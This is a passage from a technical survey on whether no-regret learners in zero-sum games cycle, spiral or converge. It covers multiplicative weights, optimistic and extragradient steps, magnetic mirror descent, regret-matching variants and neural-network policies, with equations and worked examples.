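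Theory has only recently begun to catch up. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) proves that with an interior equilibrium and a small fixed step, alternating gradient play shrinks the gap of the averaged strategies at a rate of $1/T$. The paper's numerical worst-case calculations suggest that simultaneous play achieves only $1/\sqrt{T}$. For alternating multiplicative weights, *Logarithmic Regret for Alternating Mirror Descent* (Nan and Kroer, 2026) proves that the players' total regret grows only like $\log T$, a result the paper's authors have also formalised in the proof language Lean. The step size is fixed, of order $1/\log T$, and the length of the run must be known in advance.

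Nan and Kroer's proof generalises the conserved ellipse. They correct the continuous-time energy with a series in powers of $\eta$. On $f(x,y)=xy$, the first correction is the $-\eta xy$ term, up to an overall factor of one half. In other games the full series may not converge, so they truncate it after about $\log T$ terms and show that alternating play almost conserves the truncated series.

Li and Huang found evidence against a popular explanation for the speedup, which is that alternation works like a forecast because the second player sees the opponent's new strategy before responding. They compared two versions of regret matching that give the second player the same fresh information. The alternating version adds it to the player's permanent record, while the other uses it for one prediction and then discards it. On a family of two-action games, the final gap was 5 to 154 times smaller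 with alternation. The standard versions of three other explanations also failed in a further suite of 47 matrix games.

Most of these results concern averages. For the last iterate, *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* gives a game in which one variant of regret matching converges to an equilibrium if the players alternate, but the gap stays above a positive constant if they move simultaneously from the same start. The theorem doesn't cover the variant used in Obscuro, which still has no general convergence guarantee of any kind. Alternating doesn't help every learner, either. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) proves that the total regret of alternating fictitious play can grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$.

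### Multiplicative weights goes to the edge

In an ordinary game the probabilities can't spiral outward forever, because they must stay between 0 and 1. Cheung proves that in a game with an interior equilibrium, simultaneous multiplicative weights with a fixed step converges to the boundary of the strategy space unless it starts at an equilibrium. This means that for any threshold above zero, after some point there is always at least one action whose probability is below it.

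The proof follows $G$, the measure of distance from equilibrium that stays constant in continuous time. In discrete time, each round raises $G$ by at least a quarter of

$$\sum_i \mathrm{Var}_{a \sim x_i}\!\big[e^{\eta u_i(a)} - 1\big],$$

where $u_i(a)$ is what action $a$ earns player $i$ in that round, and the variance is over the player's current mixture. This is zero only if all of each player's actions earn the same, which in the interior happens only at an equilibrium. If $G$ stayed below some ceiling, play would remain in a region that excludes both the edge and the equilibria. The increase per round would then have a positive minimum, and $G$ would eventually break through the ceiling.

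When matching pennies starts at $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$ with $\eta = 0.01$, each early lap lowers the product $p(1-p)q(1-q)$, which is conserved in continuous time, by about 4%. After about 35 laps, or 35,000 rounds, player 1's probability of heads peaks at 0.99 instead of 0.9. With $\eta = 0.1$, the same change takes about 350 rounds.

Bailey and Piliouras independently proved a more general result in 2018, in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*. As Cheung describes it, any FTRL learner whose penalty keeps every probability positive converges to the boundary, and other FTRL learners come arbitrarily close to the boundary infinitely often. The result also holds when the step size shrinks slowly.

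Play that converges to the boundary can keep moving near it. Cheung shows that if the game's only equilibrium is interior and the step is small enough, at least two probabilities each fall below any given threshold and rise back above some fixed level infinitely often. A developer who sees that the model has almost stopped using an action therefore can't conclude that the action is gone for good. The general regret guarantee still holds, so the time average ends up within order $\eta$ of equilibrium.

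Cheung and Piliouras (2019) prove in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* that multiplicative weights with a fixed step $\eta$ is also Lyapunov chaotic, meaning that small differences in the starting point grow exponentially. They measure this in the space of accumulated payoffs. A small set of starting points keeps its volume there in continuous time, but in discrete time its volume grows exponentially, so its diameter must grow too. A tiny difference doubles in time of order $1/\eta^2$. The result also covers slowly shrinking steps and players who use different algorithms from a subfamily of FTRL.

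It is less clear how much unpredictability this implies. On $f(x,y) = xy$, two nearby paths also move apart by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ per step and double their separation in about $1.39/\eta^2$ steps, yet a formula predicts the spiral. Accumulated payoffs can also move apart while strategies barely change, because near the edge a large difference in payoffs can correspond to almost the same probabilities. The separation does affect timing, so two runs that begin almost identically can end up at different points of the lap, and their final checkpoints may favour different actions.

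### Why regret can vanish while play spirals outward

Bailey and Piliouras's regret bound for the Euclidean rule in two-action games holds even with a fixed step. Their proof uses the outward spiral to establish the bound.

Once the players reach the edge, their strategies can go no further outward, but their accumulated payoffs continue to spiral outward. In matching pennies, play then follows the four-round sequence from the first section more slowly, because the losing player switches only after a long run of losses has shifted the accumulated payoffs toward the other side of the coin.

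Each lap adds roughly a constant amount to the energy, and the length of a lap is proportional to the energy. Each lap is therefore longer than the last by a roughly constant number of rounds, and the first $k$ laps take about $k^2$ rounds in total. Regret builds up only when a player's strategy changes, which happens in a bounded number of rounds per lap. After $T$ rounds the players have completed about $\sqrt{T}$ laps, so total regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ and average regret goes to zero.

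The slow growth of the laps also explains why the time average converges. If each run of heads or tails is only slightly longer than the last, the latest run makes up a shrinking fraction of the history. If the runs doubled instead, the latest would always make up about half of the history, and the average would swing forever.

Bailey and Piliouras prove that, unless the players start at the equilibrium, they both mix in only finitely many rounds. In every later round, at least one of them plays a pure strategy. In matching pennies, an opponent who knows that strategy can win every time, so the last iterate is as exploitable as it could be.

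This result is harder to extend to larger games. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, 2025) proves a $\sqrt{T}$ bound for some games with more than two actions if the players start symmetrically and the step is *large* enough. A large step makes gradient descent resemble fictitious play.

### Smaller and smaller steps

Shrinking the steps is the standard way to guarantee vanishing regret. On $f(x,y)=xy$, simultaneous steps of sizes $\eta_1, \eta_2, \dots$ multiply the distance from equilibrium by

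$$\prod_t \sqrt{1+\eta_t^2},$$

which stays finite exactly when the sum of the squared step sizes does.

With $\eta_t = 0.1/\sqrt{t}$, a common kind of schedule in regret bounds, that sum grows without limit, but only logarithmically. After a million steps the players have gone round about 32 times and moved just 7% further out. With $\eta_t = 0.1/t$ the distance never grows by more than 1% in total, but the players slow down so much that their first lap takes about $10^{27}$ steps, so they are effectively stuck near where they started. Smaller steps reduce the outward push in both cases, but nothing pulls the players inward.

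Two programs with the same learning-rate schedule can behave quite differently, depending on how they apply the rate to past payoffs. The figures above assume that each payoff keeps the weight it had when it arrived. If the learner instead multiplies its whole record by the current $\eta_t$, old payoffs lose weight as $\eta_t$ falls, which acts as damping. On $f(x,y)=xy$ with $\eta_t = 0.1/\sqrt{t}$, the distance from equilibrium then shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{t}$.

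### Random shocks

Noise pushes play outward even when the steps are infinitely small. A random kick is as likely to point inward as outward, so to a first approximation the inward and outward kicks cancel. But a sideways kick from a point on a circle always lands outside the circle, so the squared distance from the center rises on average.

The alternating players on $f(x,y)=xy$ show how little noise it takes to break a conserved orbit. Suppose each gradient carries an independent random error with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The quantity $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$, which was constant without noise, now rises by an average of exactly $2\eta^2 s^2$ per step. With $\eta = 0.1$, $s = 1$ and a start at distance 1 on one of the axes, its expected value doubles in 50 steps. Simultaneous players get both effects at once:

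$$\mathbb{E}\big[x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2\big] = (1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2) + 2\eta^2 s^2 .$$

In *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos study this effect for FTRL. They keep time continuous, so finite steps play no part, and add random shocks to each player's scores $s_i$:

$$ds_i = r_i(x)\,dt + \sigma_i(x)\,dW.$$

The first term is the noiseless rule, $W$ is Brownian motion and $\sigma_i$ sets the size of the shocks. The shocks must have some minimum strength in every direction, but that minimum can be tiny.

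One of their theorems applies to every finite game. With probability 1, each player comes within any small distance $\varepsilon$ of a pure strategy in finite time and keeps doing so, though not always with the same pure strategy. Play can converge only to a pure Nash equilibrium, so it never converges in matching pennies, which has none. The guarantee on how soon this happens is weak. For the entropy penalty with $n$ actions, the bound on the expected waiting time is exponential in $((n-1)/\varepsilon)^2$, and it grows as the noise gets weaker.

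In zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, players subject to noise provably leave any closed region of mixed strategies that doesn't touch the edge. They leave in finite expected time, but their expected time to return is infinite. The expected value of the energy that noiseless play conserves grows without limit.

Players can still return even when their expected return time is infinite. If we toss a fair coin and keep a tally of heads minus tails, starting from 1, the tally is certain to reach 0, yet the expected number of tosses is infinite because a few waits are extremely long. Cauvin and colleagues stress that noisy play need not converge to the boundary. By contrast, Cheung's theorem shows that under noiseless multiplicative weights with finite steps, play eventually leaves any region away from the boundary for good.

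*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) combines finite steps and noise. In its model, each player draws an action at random, then updates on what every action would have earned against the opponent's draw. Even players who start exactly at equilibrium soon leave it. In matching pennies with $\eta = 0.1$, if player 2 draws heads once, player 1's probability of heads rises from 0.50 to 0.55, whereas without noise both players would stay at equilibrium.

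Bailey and colleagues prove that if the game has an interior equilibrium with rational probabilities, the expected time to return to an interior region is again infinite, and the fraction of rounds spent there goes to zero. For two players, they also show that nearly all play is eventually close to pure, meaning that each player puts almost all probability on one action. This is stronger than convergence to the boundary, because a rock-paper-scissors player who mixes rock and paper equally and never plays scissors is on the boundary but not close to pure.

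All these noise results assume a fixed learning rate. Cauvin and colleagues conjecture that if the rate shrinks to zero, play in these games will instead settle at some constant distance from a central equilibrium. The noisy version of $f(x,y)=xy$ is consistent with this conjecture when the squared step sizes have a finite sum, because the total expected push from the noise is then finite.

The closed orbit is therefore a borderline case. It requires the players' distance from equilibrium to be exactly the same after each lap, and finite simultaneous steps or noisy gradients increase that distance on average. An equally small change to the learning rule can decrease it. If the rule also shrinks $x$ and $y$ by a fraction $\delta$ at each simultaneous step, the distance is multiplied by $\sqrt{(1-\delta)^2+\eta^2}$ per step. At $\eta = 0.1$, a $\delta$ of just over half a percent turns the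 outward spiral into an inward one, although noise would still keep the players some distance from the equilibrium.

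## No-regret learners that settle at equilibrium

Several learning rules keep regret low and also bring the players' current strategies to equilibrium, because each step includes a small push towards it. In some rules this push comes from a prediction of the opponent's next move, and in others it comes from a pull towards a reference strategy.

### Anticipating the opponent

On $f(x,y)=xy$, simultaneous steps spiral outward because each player responds to the opponent's old position. Suppose that both could respond to the new positions:

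$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_{t+1}, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_{t+1}.$$

Solving for the old positions, squaring and adding gives $x_t^2+y_t^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2)$. Each step now divides the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, the same factor by which an ordinary step multiplies it. The players can't take this step directly, since each would need to know the other's new position first, but they can approximate it.

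The extragradient method takes a trial step to $\hat x = x_t - \eta y_t$ and $\hat y = y_t + \eta x_t$, evaluates the gradients there, and applies them from the original position:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta \hat y = x_t - \eta y_t - \eta^2 x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta \hat x = y_t + \eta x_t - \eta^2 y_t.$$

The final terms provide the damping by pulling $x$ and $y$ towards zero. Each step multiplies the squared distance from zero by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which is below 1 for any $\eta$ between 0 and 1. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) proves that such a lookahead step reduces the distance to a solution at every iteration in a much broader class of problems.

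Optimistic gradient steps need only one evaluation per round. Each player guesses that the gradient will change by as much as it did last time:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\big[y_t + (y_t - y_{t-1})\big], \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\big[x_t + (x_t - x_{t-1})\big].$$

Since $y$ has just changed by about $\eta x$, the extra term moves $x$ by about $-\eta^2 x$, as in the extragradient method. At $\eta = 0.1$, the distance from equilibrium eventually halves about every 137 steps, whereas ordinary simultaneous steps double it about every 139. Optimistic play also diverges when $\eta$ is above about 0.58, because the steps are then too large for the guess to work.

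Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, proposed this rule for image generators. They proved that in games of the form $x^\top A y$ with unbounded strategies, the last iterate ends up close to an equilibrium. *Interaction Matters* (2018) strengthened this to exponential convergence when $A$ is square and invertible. The 2017 paper also included a toy test in which a generator learned the mean of a normal distribution against a linear discriminator. Optimistic steps converged, while ordinary gradient steps circled the correct mean. Adding momentum, penalising large gradients or training the discriminator more often narrowed the cycle but did not remove it.

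Probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1, which makes the proof harder. *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows that the squared distance to the set of equilibria, plus a small correction, falls each round by at least $\tfrac{15}{16}$ of the squared movement within that round. In a finite game, players must move at least in proportion to their distance from equilibrium, so the distance shrinks at a geometric rate, which researchers call linear convergence. This holds for every finite zero-sum game, even one with many equilibria, if the step is small enough. It can fail when the set of strategies has a curved boundary, and Wei and colleagues construct such a game, where the squared distance falls no faster than $1/t^2$.

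The optimistic version of multiplicative weights counts the latest payoff twice:

$$x_t(a) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\eta\Big[\sum_{s<t} g_s(a) + g_{t-1}(a)\Big]\Big),$$

where $g_s(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in round $s$. Wei and colleagues proved linear convergence for this rule when the equilibrium is unique. Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, proved that it converges in all smooth convex-concave problems, a class that includes every finite zero-sum game, without requiring uniqueness. Orabona found a key step, which concerns actions whose probability goes to zero, with help from ChatGPT.

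Optimism also reduces regret. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (Tsuchiya, 2025) studies optimistic multiplicative weights, also called optimistic Hedge. If both players use it with a suitable fixed rate and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, their combined regret is at most $2(\ln m + \ln n) + 1$, where $m$ and $n$ are their numbers of actions. In matching pennies this bound is about 3.8, however long they play. After 10,000 rounds, the gap of the averaged strategies is therefore at most 0.0004, compared with a bound of about 0.05 for ordinary multiplicative weights.

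This bound assumes that the opponent uses the same rule. A fixed $\eta$ still does not guarantee that average regret vanishes against an arbitrary opponent.

A rule can also converge in self-play without being no-regret. Wei and colleagues note that the extragradient method's regret can grow linearly with the number of rounds when it plays against an adversary. In *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026) study a form of multiplicative weights whose trial step is so large that it approximates a best response. They prove that this method converges geometrically when the equilibrium is unique, and that it lacks the no-regret property.

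### Why a long memory slows convergence

Optimistic multiplicative weights can take arbitrarily long to get close to equilibrium, even with two actions per player. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, prove this with the game

$$\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12+\delta & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where each entry is what the row player pays the column player and $\delta$ is small.

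The payoff of 1 initially draws the column player to the right-hand column. The bottom row then does poorly for the row player, who moves almost entirely to the top row. In that row, the two columns' payoffs differ by only $\delta$, so the column player needs on the order of $1/\delta$ rounds to drift back to the left. During the drift, the top row keeps outperforming the bottom row, and its lead in cumulative payoff for the row player grows to the order of $1/\delta$.

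At equilibrium, the column player chooses left slightly less than half the time. Once left becomes more frequent than that, the bottom row is the better choice. But the row player's record still strongly favours the top row, and takes on the order of $1/\delta$ rounds to reverse. Meanwhile the column player plays left too often, and the row player loses about a half when it could have lost nothing. The players then cycle again in smaller loops and eventually converge. In a simulation with $\delta = 0.01$, the probability of the bottom row fell below $e^{-50}$, and Cai and colleagues had to compute with 1,000 digits of precision.

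Optimistic gradient steps avoid the problem because they store probabilities instead of a full record of payoffs. Once the top row's probability reaches 1, further evidence in its favour has no effect, so the row player can start shifting probability to the bottom row as soon as that row becomes better. Optimistic FTRL with the Euclidean penalty keeps the full record and is slow in the same game.

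For any small $\delta$, the gap in this game is still a constant after $1/\delta$ rounds. So no bound that depends only on the number of actions and rounds can guarantee that the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights approaches equilibrium. Optimistic gradient steps have such a bound, of order $1/\sqrt T$. Wei and colleagues' linear rate for optimistic multiplicative weights is consistent with this because its constants depend on the payoffs and can be arbitrarily bad.

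Picking a checkpoint at random does not help much either. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025) proves that optimistic multiplicative weights guarantees no polynomial rate of convergence for the gap of a randomly chosen round. In two-action games with an interior equilibrium, however, the best round's gap falls at least as fast as $T^{-1/6}$.

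### Pulling play towards a reference

A more direct source of damping is a cost for straying from a reference point. On $f(x,y)=xy$, suppose each player feels a pull of strength $\alpha$ towards zero:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta(y_t + \alpha x_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta(x_t - \alpha y_t).$$

This is the shrinking step from the end of the previous section, with $\delta = \alpha\eta$, so the distance from equilibrium falls exactly when

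$$\eta < \frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha^2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the players converge only if $\eta$ is below about 0.0998. Their distance from equilibrium halves every 555 steps at $\eta = 0.05$ and every 1,575 steps at $\eta = 0.09$, but doubles every 1,227 steps at $\eta = 0.11$. In continuous time, any pull would make the players converge, but with finite steps, a developer who weakens the pull may also have to reduce the learning rate.

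*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* applies this idea to mixed strategies by changing the rewards. If player $i$ takes action $a_i$ and the opponent takes $a_{-i}$, player $i$ receives

$$r_i(a_i,a_{-i}) \;-\; \alpha \log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\mu_i(a_i)} \;+\; \alpha \log\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\mu_{-i}(a_{-i})},$$

where $\pi$ is the current strategy and $\mu$ is the reference. A player pays for using an action more often than the reference does, and the opponent receives that payment, so the game remains zero-sum.

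In matching pennies with a uniform reference, the replicator dynamics for player 1 become

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 2(2q-1) - \alpha \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With the new term, the speed of player 1's coordinate depends on the coordinate itself, which it did not in the recurrence proof. The area of a cloud of starting points now shrinks like $e^{-2\alpha t}$ instead of staying constant. The energy $G$ also falls. With the entropy penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the altered game's equilibrium to the current strategies shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha t}$.

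Magnetic mirror descent leaves the rewards alone and puts the pull in the update. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, define it as

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\, q_t(a) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \frac1\eta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t) \Big\}.$$

Here $q_t(a)$ is the current value of action $a$, and $\rho$ is the reference, or magnet. The first term rewards good actions, the second keeps the strategy near the magnet, and the third limits how far it moves in one step. For a finite set of actions the solution is

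$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \big[\pi_t\, \rho^{\alpha\eta}\, e^{\eta q_t}\big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

When $\alpha = 0$, the rule is ordinary multiplicative weights. When $\alpha$ is positive, the exponent divides the influence of every past payoff by $1+\alpha\eta$ each round. At $\alpha = \eta = 0.05$, a payoff loses half its influence in about 280 rounds.

Sokota and colleagues prove linear convergence if $\eta \le \alpha/L^2$, where $L$ measures how strongly one player's gradient responds to the other's strategy. For $f(x,y)=xy$, $L$ is 1, so the theorem allows steps up to 0.05 when $\alpha = 0.05$. The exact threshold for convergence in this game is $2\alpha/(1-\alpha^2)$, or about 0.1003. This differs slightly from the earlier threshold because magnetic mirror descent applies the pull at the new position.

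### The price of a fixed reference

The players settle at the equilibrium of the altered game, which normally differs from the original game's. With a uniform magnet, it is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{payoff}/\alpha}$. In matching pennies the two equilibria are the same, because the original equilibrium is already uniform.

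In a biased version of the game, which *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* uses as an illustration, the players settle away from equilibrium. Player 1 wins 1 point if both show heads and 10 if both show tails, and loses 1 if the coins differ. At equilibrium both players show heads with probability $\tfrac{11}{13}$, or about 0.85. With a uniform reference and $\alpha = 1$, player 1 settles at a probability of 0.68 and player 2 at 0.90, and a best-responding opponent gains 0.34 points per game against player 1. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.1 brings player 1 to 0.83 and cuts the opponent's gain to 0.03.

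However, a smaller $\alpha$ slows convergence. At the largest step that Sokota and colleagues' theorem allows, each round divides the bound on the divergence by $1+\alpha^2/L^2$. With $\alpha$ ten times smaller, it therefore takes about a hundred times as many rounds to shrink the bound by the same factor.

Moving the reference can remove the displacement. On $f(x,y)=xy$ with $\alpha = 0.05$, if the reference is at distance 1 from the equilibrium, the players settle about 0.05 from it. If that point becomes the new reference, they settle about 0.0025 away, and so on. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* proves that this procedure converges to an equilibrium of the original game if the players solve each altered game before moving the reference.

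Sokota and colleagues tested two versions of magnetic mirror descent, one with a magnet that trails behind the current strategy and one with a pull that weakens over time. Both approached equilibrium in small games and did about as well as counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard method for solving poker, or better. CFR+, an improved version of CFR, did best. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports that no convergence proof is known for either version of magnetic mirror descent. Neural-network versions have also performed well, including in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison of more than 7,000 training runs.

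The pull has another advantage when gradients are noisy. Suppose each gradient on $f(x,y)=xy$ has an independent error with standard deviation 1. Optimistic players typically end up about 1.4 from equilibrium, and smaller steps do not bring them closer, because both their damping and the effect of the noise scale with $\eta^2$. The damping from a pull scales with $\alpha\eta$, so smaller steps reduce the effect of the noise more than the damping, and the players end up closer to equilibrium. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the typical distance is about 0.47 with $\eta = 0.01$ and 0.14 with $\eta = 0.001$.

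### Regret matching with a lookahead

Regret matching has no explicit learning rate, so its convergence needs a different explanation. The popular variant RM+ resets negative accumulated regrets to zero, discarding an action's bad record. This helps in practice, but the last iterate can still fail to converge in a game with three actions per player. Predicting the next payoff does not always fix this.

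Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, study a variant called IREG-PRM+. It takes a trial step, as the extragradient method does, and sets its effective step size to the inverse of its regret vector's length. In self-play, this length grows but levels off, so the step size settles at a positive value. Li and Huang prove that the players then converge to a single equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game.

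Near a unique equilibrium, convergence is linear if the final step size is small enough relative to the payoffs. Li and Huang ran 216 random games and could determine the limit precisely in 184. All 184 met this condition, and the median ratio of predicted to measured convergence rate was 1.000. The rule keeps its full record of regrets, so its speed still depends on the game.

A related version predicts each payoff from the previous round and needs only one evaluation per round. Li and Huang report that Sullins and Kash proved it converges to the set of equilibria. If an opponent keeps making its predictions wrong, its regret vector keeps growing and its steps shrink, so its regret against any opponent grows no faster than $\sqrt T$. Since it also converges, it shows that no-regret learners need not cycle.

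### Learners without swap regret

Convergence can also follow from a stricter form of regret. Swap regret measures how much a player could have gained by choosing a replacement for each action and using it every time they played that action. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players always make the same move as each other and use each move a third of the time. Neither would have gained by playing one move throughout, so they have no ordinary regret. They do have swap regret, because each would have won every game by playing paper whenever they played rock, scissors whenever they played paper, and rock whenever they played scissors.

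In *Convergence of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in Self-Play*, Paes Leme, Piliouras and Schneider consider two copies of any no-swap-regret algorithm that play each other from the same starting strategy. They prove that in almost every symmetric zero-sum game, play is close to equilibrium in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

The copies always use identical strategies $x_t$. Vanishing swap regret brings their average joint play to the set of correlated equilibria, in which no player gains from any such replacement. Almost every symmetric zero-sum game has only one, in which both players independently use the same equilibrium strategy $x^*$. The average of $x_t(a)^2$ therefore approaches $x^*(a)^2$, and the average of $x_t(a)$ approaches $x^*(a)$. Then

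$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \big(x_t(a)-x^*(a)\big)^2 \;\to\; x^*(a)^2 - 2x^*(a)^2 + x^*(a)^2 = 0.$$

A learner that kept circling would have a positive variance, which the theorem rules out, so the learner must spend nearly all its time close to $x^*$. The theorem can't exclude occasional bad rounds, because a few of them do not affect average regret. A random checkpoint from a long run would therefore probably be good, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the final checkpoint is.

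The result depends on the game being symmetric. In the four-round sequence of matching pennies from the first section, the players use all four combinations of heads and tails equally often, so they have zero swap regret, but the gap is 2 in every round. The result can also fail in symmetric games if the players start with different strategies.

Paes Leme and colleagues also prove that a no-swap-regret learner must use the order in which payoffs arrived. Standard FTRL uses only the payoff totals, so it can't be a no-swap-regret learner.

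### Rates, feedback and games with more players

When players see what every action would have earned, the last iterate can approach equilibrium as quickly as the average does, at a rate of $1/T$. The 2025 paper by Cai and colleagues achieves this by making the average the strategy that the players actually use. Each player privately runs optimistic multiplicative weights but plays the running average of the private strategies. Because payoffs are linear, a player can recover what each action would earn against the opponent's latest private strategy:

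$$g_t = t\,\bar g_t - (t-1)\,\bar g_{t-1},$$

where $\bar g_t$ lists the payoffs against the opponent's average in round $t$. The gap of the strategies in use is then of order $\log d/T$ at every round $T$, where $d$ is the larger number of actions. But the subtraction magnifies errors in the observed payoffs by a factor of about $t$, and averaging remains awkward for neural networks.

Adding a pull to the game also gives a rate of nearly $1/T$, but the developer must know the number of rounds in advance to set the pull's strength, and the guarantee covers only the final round. If the pull instead weakens gradually, the guarantee covers every round, but the proven rate is about $T^{-1/4}$. Cai and colleagues cite about $T^{-1/7}$ as the best proven rate with noisy gradients.

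*The Harder Path* (2026) explains why players who see only the payoff of the action they took face a harder problem. In some two-action games, one player's equilibrium strategy makes the opponent's two actions equally good, so the closer that player gets to equilibrium, the less the opponent can learn from playing. In matching pennies, if player 1 shows heads with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, the payoffs of player 2's two actions differ by $4a$ points on average, and detecting that difference takes on the order of $1/a^2$ games.

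According to Hait and colleagues' summary of the results, the average can converge at a rate of $T^{-1/2}$ with this feedback, but the last iterate can do no better than $T^{-1/3}$ in expectation, or $T^{-1/4}$ if the guarantee must hold with high probability. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at $T^{-1/2}$, a million at $T^{-1/3}$ and 100 million at $T^{-1/4}$. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (2026) achieves $T^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, for a broader class of games with convex strategy sets.

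Hait and colleagues also show that seeing the opponent's actions restores the $T^{-1/2}$ rate for the last iterate. Their algorithm estimates the payoff table and solves a version of the game with a penalty that keeps every action in use. It does this only about $\log T$ times in $T$ rounds, and plays a fixed mixed strategy in between.

Anticipation also leads to convergence in harmonic games, where players' incentives conflict but need not be exactly opposed. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* proved that FTRL with a lookahead or optimistic step converges to equilibrium from any starting point. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, prove that this convergence is linear under a mild condition on the game. They show that both steps approximate the implicit step closely enough to dissipate the energy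 that continuous-time play conserves. Ordinary FTRL moves away from equilibrium at a geometric rate in harmonic games made up of pairwise interactions.

The table compares the main learning rules in finite two-player zero-sum games. Unless it says otherwise, players see exact payoffs for all actions.

| Learning rule | Current strategies | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| FTRL in continuous time | Cycle | Interior equilibrium |
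| Alternating gradient steps | Cycle | $f(x,y)=xy$, fixed $\eta$ below 2 |
| Simultaneous multiplicative weights | Spiral outward | Interior equilibrium, fixed $\eta$ |
| FTRL with persistent noise | Drift outward on average | Interior equilibrium, fixed learning rate |
| Optimistic gradient steps | Converge | Small fixed $\eta$ |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Converge, sometimes extremely slowly | Small fixed $\eta$ |
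| Extragradient steps | Converge | Small fixed $\eta$, two evaluations per round; not no-regret |
| Magnetic mirror descent, fixed magnet | Converge to a displaced point | $\eta \le \alpha/L^2$; no displacement if the magnet is an equilibrium |
| Reward transformation, moving reference | Converge | Continuous time; players solve each altered game before moving the reference |
| RM+ | Can cycle | Some games with mixed equilibria |
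| IREG-PRM+ | Converge | Two evaluations per round |
| No-swap-regret learners | Near equilibrium in almost all rounds | Almost any symmetric game, same algorithm and starting strategy |

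## What changes when a neural network holds the strategy

The learners in the previous sections kept a separate probability for every action. A large game has too many situations for this, so programs use a neural network that takes a situation as input and outputs a probability for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights rather than the probabilities themselves. This violates assumptions behind both the cycling and convergence theorems, so most of what researchers know about this case comes from experiments.

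### From probabilities to weights

The simplest network for matching pennies has a single weight $\theta$, which sets player 1's probability of heads to $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If player 1 follows the gradient of the payoff with respect to $\theta$, then

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 2p(1-p)(2q-1), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2(2q-1).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ appears only once in the replicator dynamics, and squaring it makes nearly pure strategies very slow to change. Against the same opponent, $p$ moves about 640 times more slowly at 0.99 than at 0.5, compared with 25 times under the replicator dynamics. The speed of $\theta$ also depends on $\theta$ itself, so the weights don't meet the condition that kept volume constant in the recurrence proof.

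With two weights, another problem is that different weights can give the same strategy. If $p = 1/(1+e^{-ab})$, the weights $(a,b) = (2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$ both give $p \approx 0.98$. Real networks have far more of this redundancy, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves every output unchanged.

The payoff is also no longer concave in the player's own parameters. Against an opponent who always shows heads, $(2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$ each earn 0.96 points per round, but their midpoint, $(0,0)$, earns 0. A learner that starts at $(0,0)$ stays there, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. It could earn 1 point per round by always showing heads, so its regret grows by 1 every round. Gradient ascent on these weights therefore lacks the regret guarantee that gradient ascent on probabilities has in this game.

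Practical optimisers often use momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, so a player keeps responding to the opponent's earlier positions. On $f(x,y)=xy$, suppose each simultaneous step is 0.9 times the previous step plus 0.001 times the current gradient. The players circle at the same speed as they would with steps of 0.01 times the gradient and no momentum, but their distance from equilibrium doubles in about 730 steps instead of 13,900.

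Most of the experiments below use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy gradient method. The program plays a batch of games, estimates each action's advantage $\hat A$, which is how much better the action did than expected, and then maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho \hat A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big),$$

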